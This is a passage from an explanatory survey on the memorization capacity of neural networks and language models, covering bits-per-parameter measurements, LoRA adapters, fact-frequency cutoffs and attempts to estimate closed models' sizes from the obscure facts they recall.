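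The square-root law also requires that the inputs not be too close together and that the network be extremely deep. If the inputs can be arbitrarily close, some sets of *N* inputs require at least (N−1)/2 parameters, even with unlimited precision. A network with *L* layers needs at least roughly N/L parameters, so 100 layers could reduce the number of parameters by a factor of about 100 at most. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training could find such a solution.

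Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved a similar result for transformers in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*. Each example is a sequence of tokens with one label. The first layers turn every token into a number, chosen so that the sums of these numbers differ between sequences. Self-attention, which combines information from different tokens, only has to average these numbers. The remaining layers look up the label as Vardi and colleagues' network does. The transformer uses roughly √*N* parameters almost regardless of sequence length, because the same parameters process every token. Kajitsuka and Sato note that each parameter needs about √*N* bits, so the total is again about *N* bits, the minimum for *N* yes-or-no labels.

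Kajitsuka and Sato's main theorem assumes that each token is already given as a list of numbers. A language model has to store these lists in an embedding table, with one row for each token in its vocabulary. They show that this table adds a number of parameters proportional to the size of the vocabulary.

### A width that grows only as the logarithm

An experiment by Basareh and colleagues seems harder to reconcile with the counting bound because it uses ordinary training and precision. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The experiment uses three relations and between 15 and 16,640 entities. It pairs every combination of subject and relation with a random entity as the object, which gives between 45 and 49,920 facts.

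They trained one-layer transformers of the GPT-2 design and searched for the smallest width at which the network recalled every fact. The width is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. It grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts:

width ≈ 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

The number of parameters outside the embedding table is 12 times the square of the width plus 15 times the width, so it grows roughly as the square of the logarithm of *N*. At the largest size, 4,617 parameters outside the table were enough for 49,920 facts.

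These 4,617 parameters cannot hold all the facts. Each fact has 16,640 possible answers and so carries 14 bits, which makes 700,000 bits in total. Even at 32 bits each, the parameters hold at most 148,000 bits, so the embedding table must hold at least 552,000. Each entity is a separate token with its own row, so the table grows with the number of entities. At the largest size it has 16,643 rows, one for each entity and relation, and 19 columns, or 316,217 parameters.

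| Facts | Entities | Smallest width | Parameters outside the table | Parameters in the table | Bits in the facts | Bits per parameter (all parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 4 | 252 | 132 | 442 | 1.15 |
| 780 | 260 | 9 | 1,107 | 2,367 | 6,257 | 1.80 |
| 12,480 | 4,160 | 16 | 3,312 | 66,608 | 150,000 | 2.15 |
| 49,920 | 16,640 | 19 | 4,617 | 316,217 | 700,000 | 2.18 |

The total therefore doesn't contradict a linear law. Basareh and colleagues report this total and find that, from 1,560 facts upwards, the networks store between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. This is close to the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured and below the 3.6 of Morris and colleagues. The number of parameters per fact rises from 4.5 at 780 facts to 6.4 at 49,920, because each fact carries more bits when there are more possible answers.

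A linear law would predict the logarithmic width. Each entity has three facts, and each fact carries log₂(number of entities) bits. With 16,640 entities, that is 42 bits per entity. If a parameter stores about 2.2 bits, the entity's row needs about 19 parameters, which is the width that Basareh and colleagues found. Doubling the number of entities adds one bit to each fact and only one or two columns to the table, but it also doubles the number of rows.

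In another test, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 but went from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. The necessary width rose from 6 to 45. With fewer entities, the table still shrank from 55,302 parameters to 8,640, while the rest of the network grew from 522 parameters to 24,975. The bits per parameter changed much less, from 2.2 to 1.8. Other parameters had to store the information that no longer fit in the table.

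Adding layers has a similar effect. At a fixed width of 8, a network with 16 layers recalled 4,850 facts, compared with 730 for one layer. Basareh and colleagues describe this growth as sublinear, since 16 times the layers stored only 6.6 times the facts. However, the total number of parameters, including the table, grew only about ninefold. The number of bits stored grew by about the same factor, so both networks stored about 2 bits per parameter.

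The logarithmic law could not hold indefinitely with a fixed vocabulary, which most language models have. Suppose a model with 50,000 tokens had to store 10 million facts of the same kind, using several tokens to name each entity. The formula gives a width of 34, or about 1.7 million parameters including the table. At 32 bits each, those parameters could hold 55 million bits, but the facts contain 217 million. Basareh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the law with a table of fixed size.

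### Training and tuning

Basareh and colleagues blame short training for the linear growth in earlier experiments, so they showed their networks every fact up to 40,000 times, compared with 1,000 times in Allen-Zhu and Li's main measurements. They also tuned settings that earlier work had not, such as the schedule for reducing the learning rate. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the necessary width grew roughly as *N* to the power of 0.75, so the number of parameters outside the table grew roughly as *N* to the power of 1.5, which is faster than linear growth.

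This is good evidence that poor training can make a network's capacity look much smaller than it is. Poor training can also hide how much rules reduce the network size needed. Some datasets contained facts that followed from others, for example because every relation held in both directions. From 360 facts upwards, well-tuned networks needed a smaller width for these datasets than for random facts, while poorly tuned ones needed the same width for both. But even with better training, the relation between bits and total parameters was still linear.

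It may still be possible to store more bits in each parameter. Basareh and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-3, a newer transformer design, which recalled 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while the GPT-2 design needed a width of about 14. Counting all parameters, the OLMo-3 network stored about 5.3 bits per parameter if it used one embedding table for both input and output, as the GPT-2 networks did, or 2.7 if it used two.

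## Bits stored per parameter in trained language models

Most published capacities of trained language models lie between 0.5 and 4 bits per parameter. Much of the spread comes from differences in how the networks were trained and what counts as stored.

### Facts in invented biographies

In the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li generated, each person has one of 160 million possible names and six attributes that carry information: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. Each time a person appears in training, a program picks one of 50 templates for each sentence and shuffles the sentences, so the wording almost never repeats. Each appearance counts as one exposure, whatever the wording.

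The measurement rests on a lower bound for the information in the parameters. Suppose somebody has the trained network and a code for the facts that uses the network's predictions. These two things are enough to rebuild all the facts, so their combined length must on average be at least the entropy of the facts. The parameters must therefore hold at least the entropy minus the codelength. For *N* people, this gives:

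bits stored = N × (log₂ N₀ − name codelength) + N × (log₂ S₀ − attribute codelength)

Here *N*₀ is the number of possible names and *S*₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. *S*₀ is about 212 trillion, so log₂ *S*₀ is the 47.6 bits given earlier. The codelengths are averages per person, computed directly from the network's losses on the relevant tokens.

Names need a separate term because even a perfect network cannot predict whose biography comes next. With 10 million people, it can at best give each name a probability of one in 10 million, for a codelength of 23.3 bits. A network that had never seen the data would have to spread its probability over all 160 million possible names, for a codelength of 27.3 bits. The perfect network has therefore stored 4 bits per person about which names occur.

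Each of the 10 million people therefore accounts for 51.6 bits, or 516 million bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, storing them takes about 258 million parameters. The counting argument alone gives a minimum of only 32 million 16-bit parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network with 20 layers and a width of 1,024, or about 255 million parameters, on 10 million people with 1,000 exposures each. Training took 8.5 days on 64 graphics processors, and the result agreed with 2 bits per parameter.

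The best networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters, all trained for 1,000 exposures, stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Networks learned nearly all of the data whenever it contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter. At this more cautious rate, 287 million parameters should be enough to store the data about the 10 million people.

The figure was nearly the same for deep, narrow networks as for shallow, wide ones, although single-layer networks stored slightly fewer bits per parameter. It also stayed at 2 or above when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the biographies with artificial ID codes, varying the number of attributes from 1 to 50 and the number of possible values from 10 to 10,000.

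A network that can complete a biography may still be unable to answer questions about the person. To check this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network further on questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half. The networks could answer questions about most of the facts they had memorized. Only networks right at the limit of their capacity did noticeably worse, with accuracy lower by a factor of 1.2. These results depended on varying the wording of each biography. When the wording was always the same, networks still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, but earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li found that such networks could answer almost none of the questions. The number of bits stored is therefore only an upper limit on the facts that users can get out of a network.

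### Exposures, experts and junk

With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, the best networks stored about 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, storing the facts about the 10 million people would take more than 500 million parameters. Real facts appear at very different frequencies, so a single figure for a whole language model leaves out a lot of variation. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that one pass through a large collection of web pages may contain a well-known fact a million times and an obscure one only once.

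Differences in network design also matter mainly when training is short. The designs of the open language models LLaMA and Mistral stored about as much per parameter as GPT-2 after 1,000 exposures, but about 1.3 times less after 100. Allen-Zhu and Li changed the LLaMA design back to GPT-2's one component at a time and traced most of the gap to its gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two signals together and are harder to train. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, unlike attention layers. Removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5 after 100 exposures but made no difference after 1,000, so attention layers can store facts too.

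A mixture of experts is a network that contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them on each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one with 32 experts in each layer, which used 8.8% of its parameters at a time. After 1,000 exposures, it stored about 1.5 bits per parameter, 1.3 times less than an ordinary network. After 100 exposures, it stored 1.5 times less than an ordinary network. The 1.5 bits per parameter amount to 17 bits for each active parameter. A 16-bit parameter cannot hold 17 bits, so the facts must be spread over experts that are inactive most of the time. The network's capacity to store facts therefore depends on its total number of parameters, even though the active number determines how much computation each token takes.

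The largest losses came from junk data. In this experiment, seven out of every eight training tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared too rarely for the network to learn much about them. The useful people still had 100 exposures each, but the network stored 20 times less about them than it did without the junk. The junk can't have filled up the parameters, because the network learned almost nothing about it. Instead, it slowed down the learning of useful facts. More exposures made up for most of this:

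| Exposures of useful facts, with junk | Capacity compared with 100 exposures without junk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times lower |
| 300 | 3 times lower |
| 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |

When the same seven eighths of the training data was junk that repeatedly described only 1,000 people, the network stored as much about the people in the useful data as it did without junk.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that putting the same special token in front of every useful biography recovered much of the lost capacity. At 100 exposures, this reduced the loss of capacity from 20-fold to 2-fold, and at 300 exposures the network matched one trained on the useful facts 100 times without junk. The network learned from training alone that the text after this token was worth learning. Developers could do something similar by starting each training document with the name of the website it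 came from.

These results make it harder to apply the 2-bit figure to commercial models. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a well-trained network with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. But the largest network they tested had half a billion parameters, and the calculation assumes that every fact gets about 1,000 exposures during training and that junk data doesn't slow learning.

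### Random tokens

Biographies contain facts, but also grammar and stock phrases, which a network can predict by learning rules. Morris and colleagues divide what a network learns from a dataset into two parts. Generalization is information about the process that produced the data, such as English grammar. Unintended memorization is information about the particular texts in the training set. For ordinary text, they estimate unintended memorization by measuring how many fewer bits the trained network needs to encode the text than a reference model that stands in for good general knowledge of the language.

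When every token is drawn independently and uniformly at random, no sequence helps to predict another, so every bit saved is memorization and no reference model is needed. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) uses the same method with sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits.

To find the capacity, the experimenters add sequences until the total number of bits stored stops growing. For example, one of Tan and colleagues' adapters stored 620,000 bits when the data contained 1.4 million, and only 5% more, 653,000, when the data contained 5.8 million. The adapter saved less than a quarter of a bit on sequences it had never seen, as expected if the sequences share no pattern it could generalize.

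Morris and colleagues obtained their figures of 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter in this way. They also trained networks on real text. Networks with enough capacity to memorize their whole training set did so and predicted new text poorly. Once the training set contained more bits than a network could store, the network memorized less about each text, and its loss on new text stopped rising and began to fall. They argue that a network without space for individual texts has to save space by storing what the texts have in common.

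Large language models are far beyond this point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter could store an average of only 0.0036 bits per token. It can still memorize some passages word for word, especially if they appear many times, but only a tiny part of its training data.

### When networks learn the rule instead

The original summary of *How much can language models memorize?* described the change as the point where "grokking" begins. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 says only that models begin to generalize. The earlier wording was confusing because grokking usually refers to a change during a single training run. The network first fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones, then much later suddenly succeeds on those too.

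Song and Ye investigated how large a network has to be for grokking, in which it memorizes its training examples before learning the rule behind them. Using division modulo a prime, they found that a network can learn the rule directly even when it has enough capacity to memorize the examples. With the prime 107, a network of about 137,000 parameters had a measured capacity almost three times the information in its training labels, yet in at least one of ten runs it mastered the unseen examples without any delay.

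Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing the examples and learning the rule. They measured how long networks took to memorize random labels, and found that the time depended mainly on the fraction *f* of the network's capacity that the labels would fill:

epochs to memorize ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f)

By this formula, filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 epochs (passes over the training data), and filling half takes about 3,100. A small network has to fill more of its capacity to memorize the data, so it memorizes slowly and finds the rule first, even if it has enough capacity to memorize everything. A larger network memorizes quickly, which makes grokking possible. Across ten different primes, the network size at which memorizing and finding the rule take equally long closely tracked the size at which grokking began, though grokking began in networks about a third smaller.

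The formula may also explain why measuring capacity takes so much training. If the time to store random data grows exponentially as the network fills up, an experiment with a fixed training budget will stop before the network is full. Song and Ye fitted the formula only up to about half of capacity, so applying it to a nearly full network is an extrapolation.

Song and Ye's networks stored only 0.785 bits per parameter, probably in part because their training discouraged memorization. Weight decay shrank every parameter by 0.1% at each step unless the training examples offset the shrinkage, and dropout randomly switched off a fifth of the signals in part of each layer. Tan and colleagues used neither method. The networks in Song and Ye's capacity test were also tiny, with about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Song and Ye needed the figure to compare networks trained in the same way, and they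 say it is not an upper limit for the design.

### Adapters

The most common kind of adapter, LoRA, changes a matrix *W* of the frozen network by adding the product of two thin matrices:

W + (a/r) · B · A

Here *a* is a fixed scale and *r* is the rank, the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-1 adapter trains 2,000 parameters instead of a million. Developers often share adapters as separate files, so an adapter's capacity also limits how much private training data its file could reveal.

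Tan and colleagues trained adapters of different shapes on a small frozen network and trained the whole network for comparison. The figures are in bits per trainable parameter.

| What training could change | Trainable parameters | After 16,000 steps | After 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
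| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
| 190 trained vectors placed before the input | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Morris and colleagues, a separate group, found a similar value of 3.83 bits per parameter, which supports the result for the whole network. Adapters store fewer bits per parameter, and the number depends on their shape. Raising the rank from 1 to 16 increased the number of parameters 16-fold but the bits stored about 23-fold.

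Where an adapter is placed affects how much it stores, even when the number of parameters is almost the same. An adapter on the feed-forward layers stored 51% more bits per parameter than one on the attention layers. On *Qwen2.5-0.5B*, an open language model with half a billion parameters, the feed-forward adapter stored more than four times as much, 2.27 bits per parameter against 0.53. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because a feed-forward adapter changes the prediction at a position directly, while an attention adapter has to work through averages over earlier positions. Their results are compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that attention layers can store as many facts as feed-forward layers, because Allen-Zhu and Li trained all of the attention parameters, and the two designs stored equal amounts only after long training. Tan and colleagues' attention adapter was also still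 improving faster than the feed-forward one at the end of training, and on Qwen it was very sensitive to the learning rate.

A frozen network can also limit how much an adapter stores simply because its outputs are too small. A rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a frozen network with random parameters, compared with 2.80 on a network trained on Wikipedia text. The random network's final layer produced such small numbers that no token could get a probability above about 2%, so the adapter could save at most about half of each token's 11 bits. When Tan and colleagues gave each network a single trainable number that multiplied these outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random network and 2.96 on the Wikipedia network. The adapter therefore didn't need the knowledge in a trained network to store information.

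Starting from the Wikipedia network may even be a slight disadvantage for storing random data, because its initial predictions are wrong for such data. Before any adapter training, the network needed an average of 1,165 bits to encode each sequence, which contains only 704 bits of information. An adapter has to remove the extra 461 bits before any storage registers in the measurement. When the dataset was much larger than an adapter could hold, the adapter sometimes failed to do this for any sequence, and the measured capacity was zero.

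Adapters on Qwen networks with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter, and these figures were still rising when training stopped. Even at 2 bits, a rank-16 adapter for a network with 7 billion parameters could store about 10 megabytes of random data. An adapter that has learned a task normally uses much less, and reinforcement learning stores less about the training examples than supervised training does.

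### What each study counts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the results of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Morris and colleagues into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The range is reasonable for rough estimates, but its two ends come from different measurements.

| Study | Data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies in varied wording | Names and six attributes | 2.0 to 2.3 |
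| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | Every token | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole network | Random tokens | Every token | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA | Random tokens | Every token, per trainable parameter | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Song and Ye | Random inputs with random labels | One label per example | 0.8 |

Longer training is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2 and 3.6 bits, since Basareh and colleagues also found about 2 bits for facts after up to 40,000 exposures. The tasks may differ in difficulty. To continue a random sequence, a network only needs to recognize the preceding tokens, which always appear in the same order. In the biographies, it has to produce a person's employer after the name in any of 50 wordings, with the other facts in any order.

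Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, provide the most direct comparison because they measured the same networks in both ways. They trained networks with about 2 to 47 million parameters on biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. The first method used the formula for names and attributes. The second, modelled on Morris and colleagues, compared the codelength of all the text about people in the training data with that of text about new people. At 16-bit precision, the second method gave results 1.55 to 2.13 times as high as the first. The gap between 2 and 3.6 is a factor of 1.8, which is within that range, so the choice of method could account for all of it.

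Paudel and Sheshappanavar interpret the excess as information about individuals outside the six attributes, and they leave open which method is closer to the truth. Part of the excess may also come from the reference point. A network trained on millions of birth dates tends to make confident, wrong guesses about people it has never seen, so its codelength for new people is longer than that of a network that knows nothing. Measuring from this inflated baseline would overstate what the network has stored about the people it has seen. The original experiments with random tokens avoid this problem because the entropy of a random sequence is known exactly. The comparison therefore shows that the result depends heavily on the method, but it can't be used to convert one published figure into the other.

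Which parameters are counted makes a smaller difference. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the rows of the vocabulary table for tokens that never appear in their data, so they count 88 million parameters in the smallest GPT-2 network instead of 124 million. In one of Paudel and Sheshappanavar's networks, leaving out the input and output vocabulary tables entirely raises the result from 1.72 to 1.97 bits per parameter.

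Studies also differ in how they treat bad predictions. Tan and colleagues count a sequence as zero if the network predicts it worse than chance. Song and Ye subtract such failures from the total, so a few confident mistakes can cancel out many correct answers. The choice affects capacity measurements because they deliberately give the network more than it can learn. It would make no difference if the network had learned everything.

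### Why these figures are not ceilings

All these figures are lower bounds on capacity, so better training could raise them. Allen-Zhu and Li found that none of the many networks they tested exceeded 2.3 bits per parameter, but all of those networks learned by similar methods.

Several results suggest that models can store more bits per parameter than they usually do. The networks and LoRA adapters that Tan and colleagues trained still gained 2% to 7% in capacity between 128,000 and 256,000 training steps. The newer transformer design that Basareh and colleagues tested stored up to 5.3 bits per parameter by one way of counting. Paudel and Sheshappanavar studied networks whose parameters can take only three values, and raised the measured capacity from 0.16 to 0.41 bits per parameter just by changing how the learning rate falls during training.

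So for the 10 million people, it is impossible to use fewer than 32 million 16-bit parameters, while a network with 150 million would be surprising but is not ruled out. Most estimates of the size a language model needs use the measured figures, so a smaller model would be unlikely rather than impossible. Still, capacity has stayed within a factor of about two across many designs and dataset sizes whenever training was long and did not discourage memorization. A sudden tenfold improvement from a new training method seems unlikely, though nobody has proved that it can't happen.

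### Where the other bits go

At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a network with 16-bit parameters uses between an eighth and a quarter of its file to store training data. Allen-Zhu and Li took networks that stored 2 bits per parameter and rounded each parameter from 16 bits to 8. The networks still recalled almost all the facts they had stored, so half of the file had contributed almost nothing to recalling them.

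Some of the remaining bits are redundant because different files can describe the same network. For example, rearranging the neurons of a layer, along with their connections, changes the file but not the network's output. However, neuron order accounts for very few of the remaining bits. A feed-forward layer with 4,096 neurons and a width of 1,024 has about 8.4 million parameters, and the order of its neurons accounts for log₂(4,096!), or about 43,000 bits, which is 0.005 bits per parameter.

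A more important reason is that a network can use the fine digits of a parameter only if it has a way to read them. In a single threshold unit, for example, most small changes to a weight do not change any of its outputs. Ordinary language models also have far fewer layers than the constructions that read a thousand bits from one parameter, and they do not learn to use their layers in this way.

Training also spreads each fact over many parameters, because every example adjusts all of them slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li found that removing the last layer of a network near its storage capacity could destroy much more than that layer's proportional share of the facts. Each parameter therefore helps store many facts, and a value that suits one can interfere with another.

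A parameter needs about 12 distinguishable settings to carry an average of 3.6 bits, and a 4-bit parameter has 16. Yet when Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained networks to 4 bits, the networks kept only 0.7 bits per parameter, and those of Paudel and Sheshappanavar kept about 0.14 after the same step. Networks trained at 4 bits from the start stored 1.0 to 1.2 bits per parameter, still less than a third of the 4-bit limit. A network trained at 16 bits can rely on small differences between values that rounding to 4 bits erases, whereas training at 4 bits has to find values that work on the coarser scale. With three possible values per parameter, the limit is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the best schedule reached about a quarter of it. Lower precision therefore brings the theoretical limit closer to the measured capacity, but so far it has not led to networks that use the full capacity of their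 parameters.

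## Recall of real-world facts and what it reveals about model size

In the capacity experiments, researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew how many bits it contained and how often each fact appeared. Nobody knows either figure for the text that commercial language models train on. Some real facts, such as a country's capital, also appear far more often than others, such as the founding year of a village museum. This affects which facts a model of a given size retains, so some researchers have tried to estimate a model's size from the obscure facts it can recall.

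### Fact capacity on real data

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 20 million to 500 million parameters on a table of 10 million real companies. Each fact gave one attribute of a company, such as its founding date. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still recall at least 95% of them. For a fixed number of passes over the data, capacity rose linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with at most 38 million parameters outside the embedding table predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million.

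A model could hardly memorize any set of facts to this standard with fewer than about 35 passes over them, and capacity kept rising until about 1,000 passes.

Capacity also grew linearly with model size for facts from Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters outside the embedding table, or about 67 per fact, to memorize all of Wikidata in 100 passes. At 2 bits per parameter, a fact that carries 20 bits would need only 10 parameters. The estimate therefore describes what their training method achieved in 100 passes, extrapolated to a model thousands of times larger than any they trained. In 2024 they judged that training such a model would be very costly. Some open models are now larger, but obscure facts still don't appear nearly 100 times in ordinary training data.

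Part of the inefficiency came from redundant facts. A model that learned both who runs each company and which company each person runs recalled no more facts than a model that learned the two directions for different companies. Models also saved no capacity on facts that could be derived from others by subtraction, such as the difference in longitude between two companies. They saved capacity only on closely related attributes of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type. Better training might reduce this waste, since Basareh and colleagues' well-tuned networks needed less width when facts followed from one another.

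### The frequency cutoff

If a model cannot store every fact, training should favour the common ones, because learning them reduces the average error most. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out the best way to divide a limited memory among facts of different frequencies. They assumed that frequencies follow a power law, so that the fact at rank *i* appears with probability proportional to *i*^(−s), for some *s* above 1. They also assumed that a fact's excess codelength, meaning the bits needed to encode it beyond the unavoidable minimum, shrinks exponentially with the memory given to that fact.

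Suppose that each bit of memory halves the excess codelength of one fact. The best use of the next bit is always the fact whose excess codelength, multiplied by its frequency, is currently largest. Repeating this step until the memory is full gives a simple rule:

bits for a fact = log₂(frequency of the fact / cutoff frequency)

Facts below the cutoff get no bits. A fact twice as frequent as the cutoff gets one bit, and a fact eight times as frequent gets three. More memory lowers the cutoff. If fact frequencies follow a power law, adding up the bits shows that the number of facts above the cutoff grows in proportion to total memory, which agrees with the linear capacity Lu and colleagues measured.

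The average excess codelength falls more slowly, because each additional fact is rarer than the last. Pan and colleagues proved that this excess is proportional to *C*^(1−s) for a memory of *C* bits. Ten times the memory therefore reduces it by 44% when *s* is 1.25 and by 90% when *s* is 2.

They tested the theory on invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, but with some people appearing far more often than others. Small models learned only the most frequent facts, and larger ones added progressively rarer facts. Each model size had a frequency threshold below which accuracy collapsed, even though the model had seen the facts many times and trained for long enough. When everyone appeared equally often, the loss instead hardly changed with model size until a critical size, then fell sharply and levelled off again. With equal frequencies, no fact has priority, so a model that is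 too small learns little about any fact.

The theory assumes that a model uses its memory ideally. In real training, the model learns rare facts poorly because it sees them too few times. Either a shortage of memory or too few exposures can produce a cutoff, but the cutoff measures the model's size only if a shortage of memory causes it.

### Why accuracy follows the logarithm of size

A model with ten times the parameters can store roughly ten times as many facts, but its score on a typical knowledge test rises by only a fixed number of percentage points, because test questions are rarely a uniform sample of all facts. Suppose there are a billion facts, each mentioned in inverse proportion to its rank, and a model stores the most common ones first.

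| Facts stored | Accuracy if every fact is equally likely to be a question | Accuracy if questions are as common as mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 68% |
| 10 million | 1% | 78% |
| 100 million | 10% | 89% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy rises linearly with the number of facts a model stores if the test draws its questions evenly from all facts, but it rises by about 11 points per tenfold increase in stored facts if questions are drawn in proportion to how often each fact is mentioned. A test gives almost the same result as the latter if its questions are spread evenly over levels of obscurity, with each level containing ten times as many facts as the one before. The logarithmic trend therefore reflects the mix of questions, and the number of bits stored can still be linear in the number of parameters.

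### Estimating a model's size from what it recalls

Many companies keep the sizes of their models secret. In April 2026, Bojie Li of the company Pine AI published *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, an attempt to estimate these sizes by asking the models questions. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. The easy questions include the capital of Norway, and the hardest include what the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into. Li took 557 of the questions from Wikidata and 345 from records of computer scientists. A language model generated another 401, and most of these ended up in the two easiest tiers because a model can only write questions about facts it already knows.

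Six reference models define seven tiers of questions. The smallest model was *Qwen 2.5* with half a billion parameters, the fifth was *Kimi K2.5* with about a trillion, and the sixth was Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, whose size is secret. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six answers correctly.

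In the first version, a right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. A model's overall score was the average over the seven tiers. Li compared the scores of 89 open-weight models, whose public parameter counts ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion, with the logarithm of their size. Each tenfold increase in size added 14.7 percentage points to the score, and a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation in scores. Li then left out each model in turn and estimated its size from a line fitted to the others. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.6, and 88% were within a factor of three of the true size.

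Part of this straight line follows from the design of the test. A model like the smallest reference model should get one of the seven tiers right, or 14%, and a model like *Kimi K2.5* should get five, or 71%. *Kimi K2.5* has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the smallest reference model, or 3.3 factors of ten. Models that merely resembled the reference models would therefore gain about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size, which is close to what Li measured. The more informative result is that more than 80 other models also lie near the line. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that didn't use these reference models, supports this result, since the logarithm of size accounted for 90% of the variation among the ten open models with published scores.

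OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%. Extending the line to that score gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. The estimate is about six times the size of the largest model used to fit the line.

### The reanalysis and the revision

Two outside researchers, credited in the revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* as Sturb and LawrenceC, reran the analysis and found that this estimate depended on an undisclosed step. The paper stated that a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative score to zero. For example, a model that got 5% of a tier right and the rest wrong should have scored −90%, but the code recorded 0.

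Small models tend to guess more when they don't know the answer, so this floor raised their scores most and made the line flatter. On a flatter line, the same difference in scores corresponds to a larger difference in size, so the floor increased the size estimates for the models with the highest scores.

The reanalysis also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several researchers or places had the same name. Removing those questions and the floor lowered the estimate for *GPT-5.5* to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The estimate for *Kimi K2.5*, whose true size is 1.04 trillion, fell from 3.1 trillion to 0.68 trillion. The corrected line fitted the open models less well than the original. Sturb and LawrenceC presented the 1.5 trillion figure as evidence of how much the method's results depend on such choices, not as a reliable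 estimate for *GPT-5.5*. They still considered the core idea sound. In reply, Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

Li's revised version corrects or replaces faulty questions and uses 93 open-weight models, and wrong answers no longer lose points. No tier can then score below zero, so the floor makes no difference. The estimate comes from the formula:

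size in billions of parameters = 10^((accuracy − 0.242) / 0.159)

*GPT-5.5* now gets 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Each percentage point in the score changes the estimate by about 16%, so a ten-point difference changes it by a factor of more than four.

Dropping the penalty also showed that some models know some of the most obscure facts. Nearly every model scored zero on the seventh tier in the first version, but leading models answer 22% to 28% of it correctly in the revision.

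Li chose not to penalise wrong answers because this leaves nothing to adjust and because a penalty barely improves the fit. But "I don't know" then scores the same as a wrong answer, which favours models that guess. The revised paper shows how much the estimates depend on this choice. In the rows with a penalty, negative tier scores count as zero.

| Score for a wrong answer | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
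|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 trillion | 3.5 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 0.54 trillion |
| −0.5 | 5.2 trillion | 4.9 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 0.92 trillion |
| −1 | 5.7 trillion | 4.8 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| −2 | 5.4 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* appears to be four times as large as Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* when wrong answers carry no penalty, but slightly smaller under the heaviest penalty. *GPT-4.1* almost always guesses when it can't recall a fact, while *Opus 4.7* often declines to answer. The fit to open models doesn't show which penalty gives the right sizes, because the line accounts for 91% to 94% of the variation under each penalty.

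### Total parameters and the flat time trend

Two other results matter more for the theory of storage than the estimates for closed models. One is that the total number of parameters in mixture-of-experts models accounted for more of the variation in their scores than the active number did (79% compared with 51% in the first version, and 67% compared with 41% in the revision). This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that such networks store facts in experts that are inactive most of the time.

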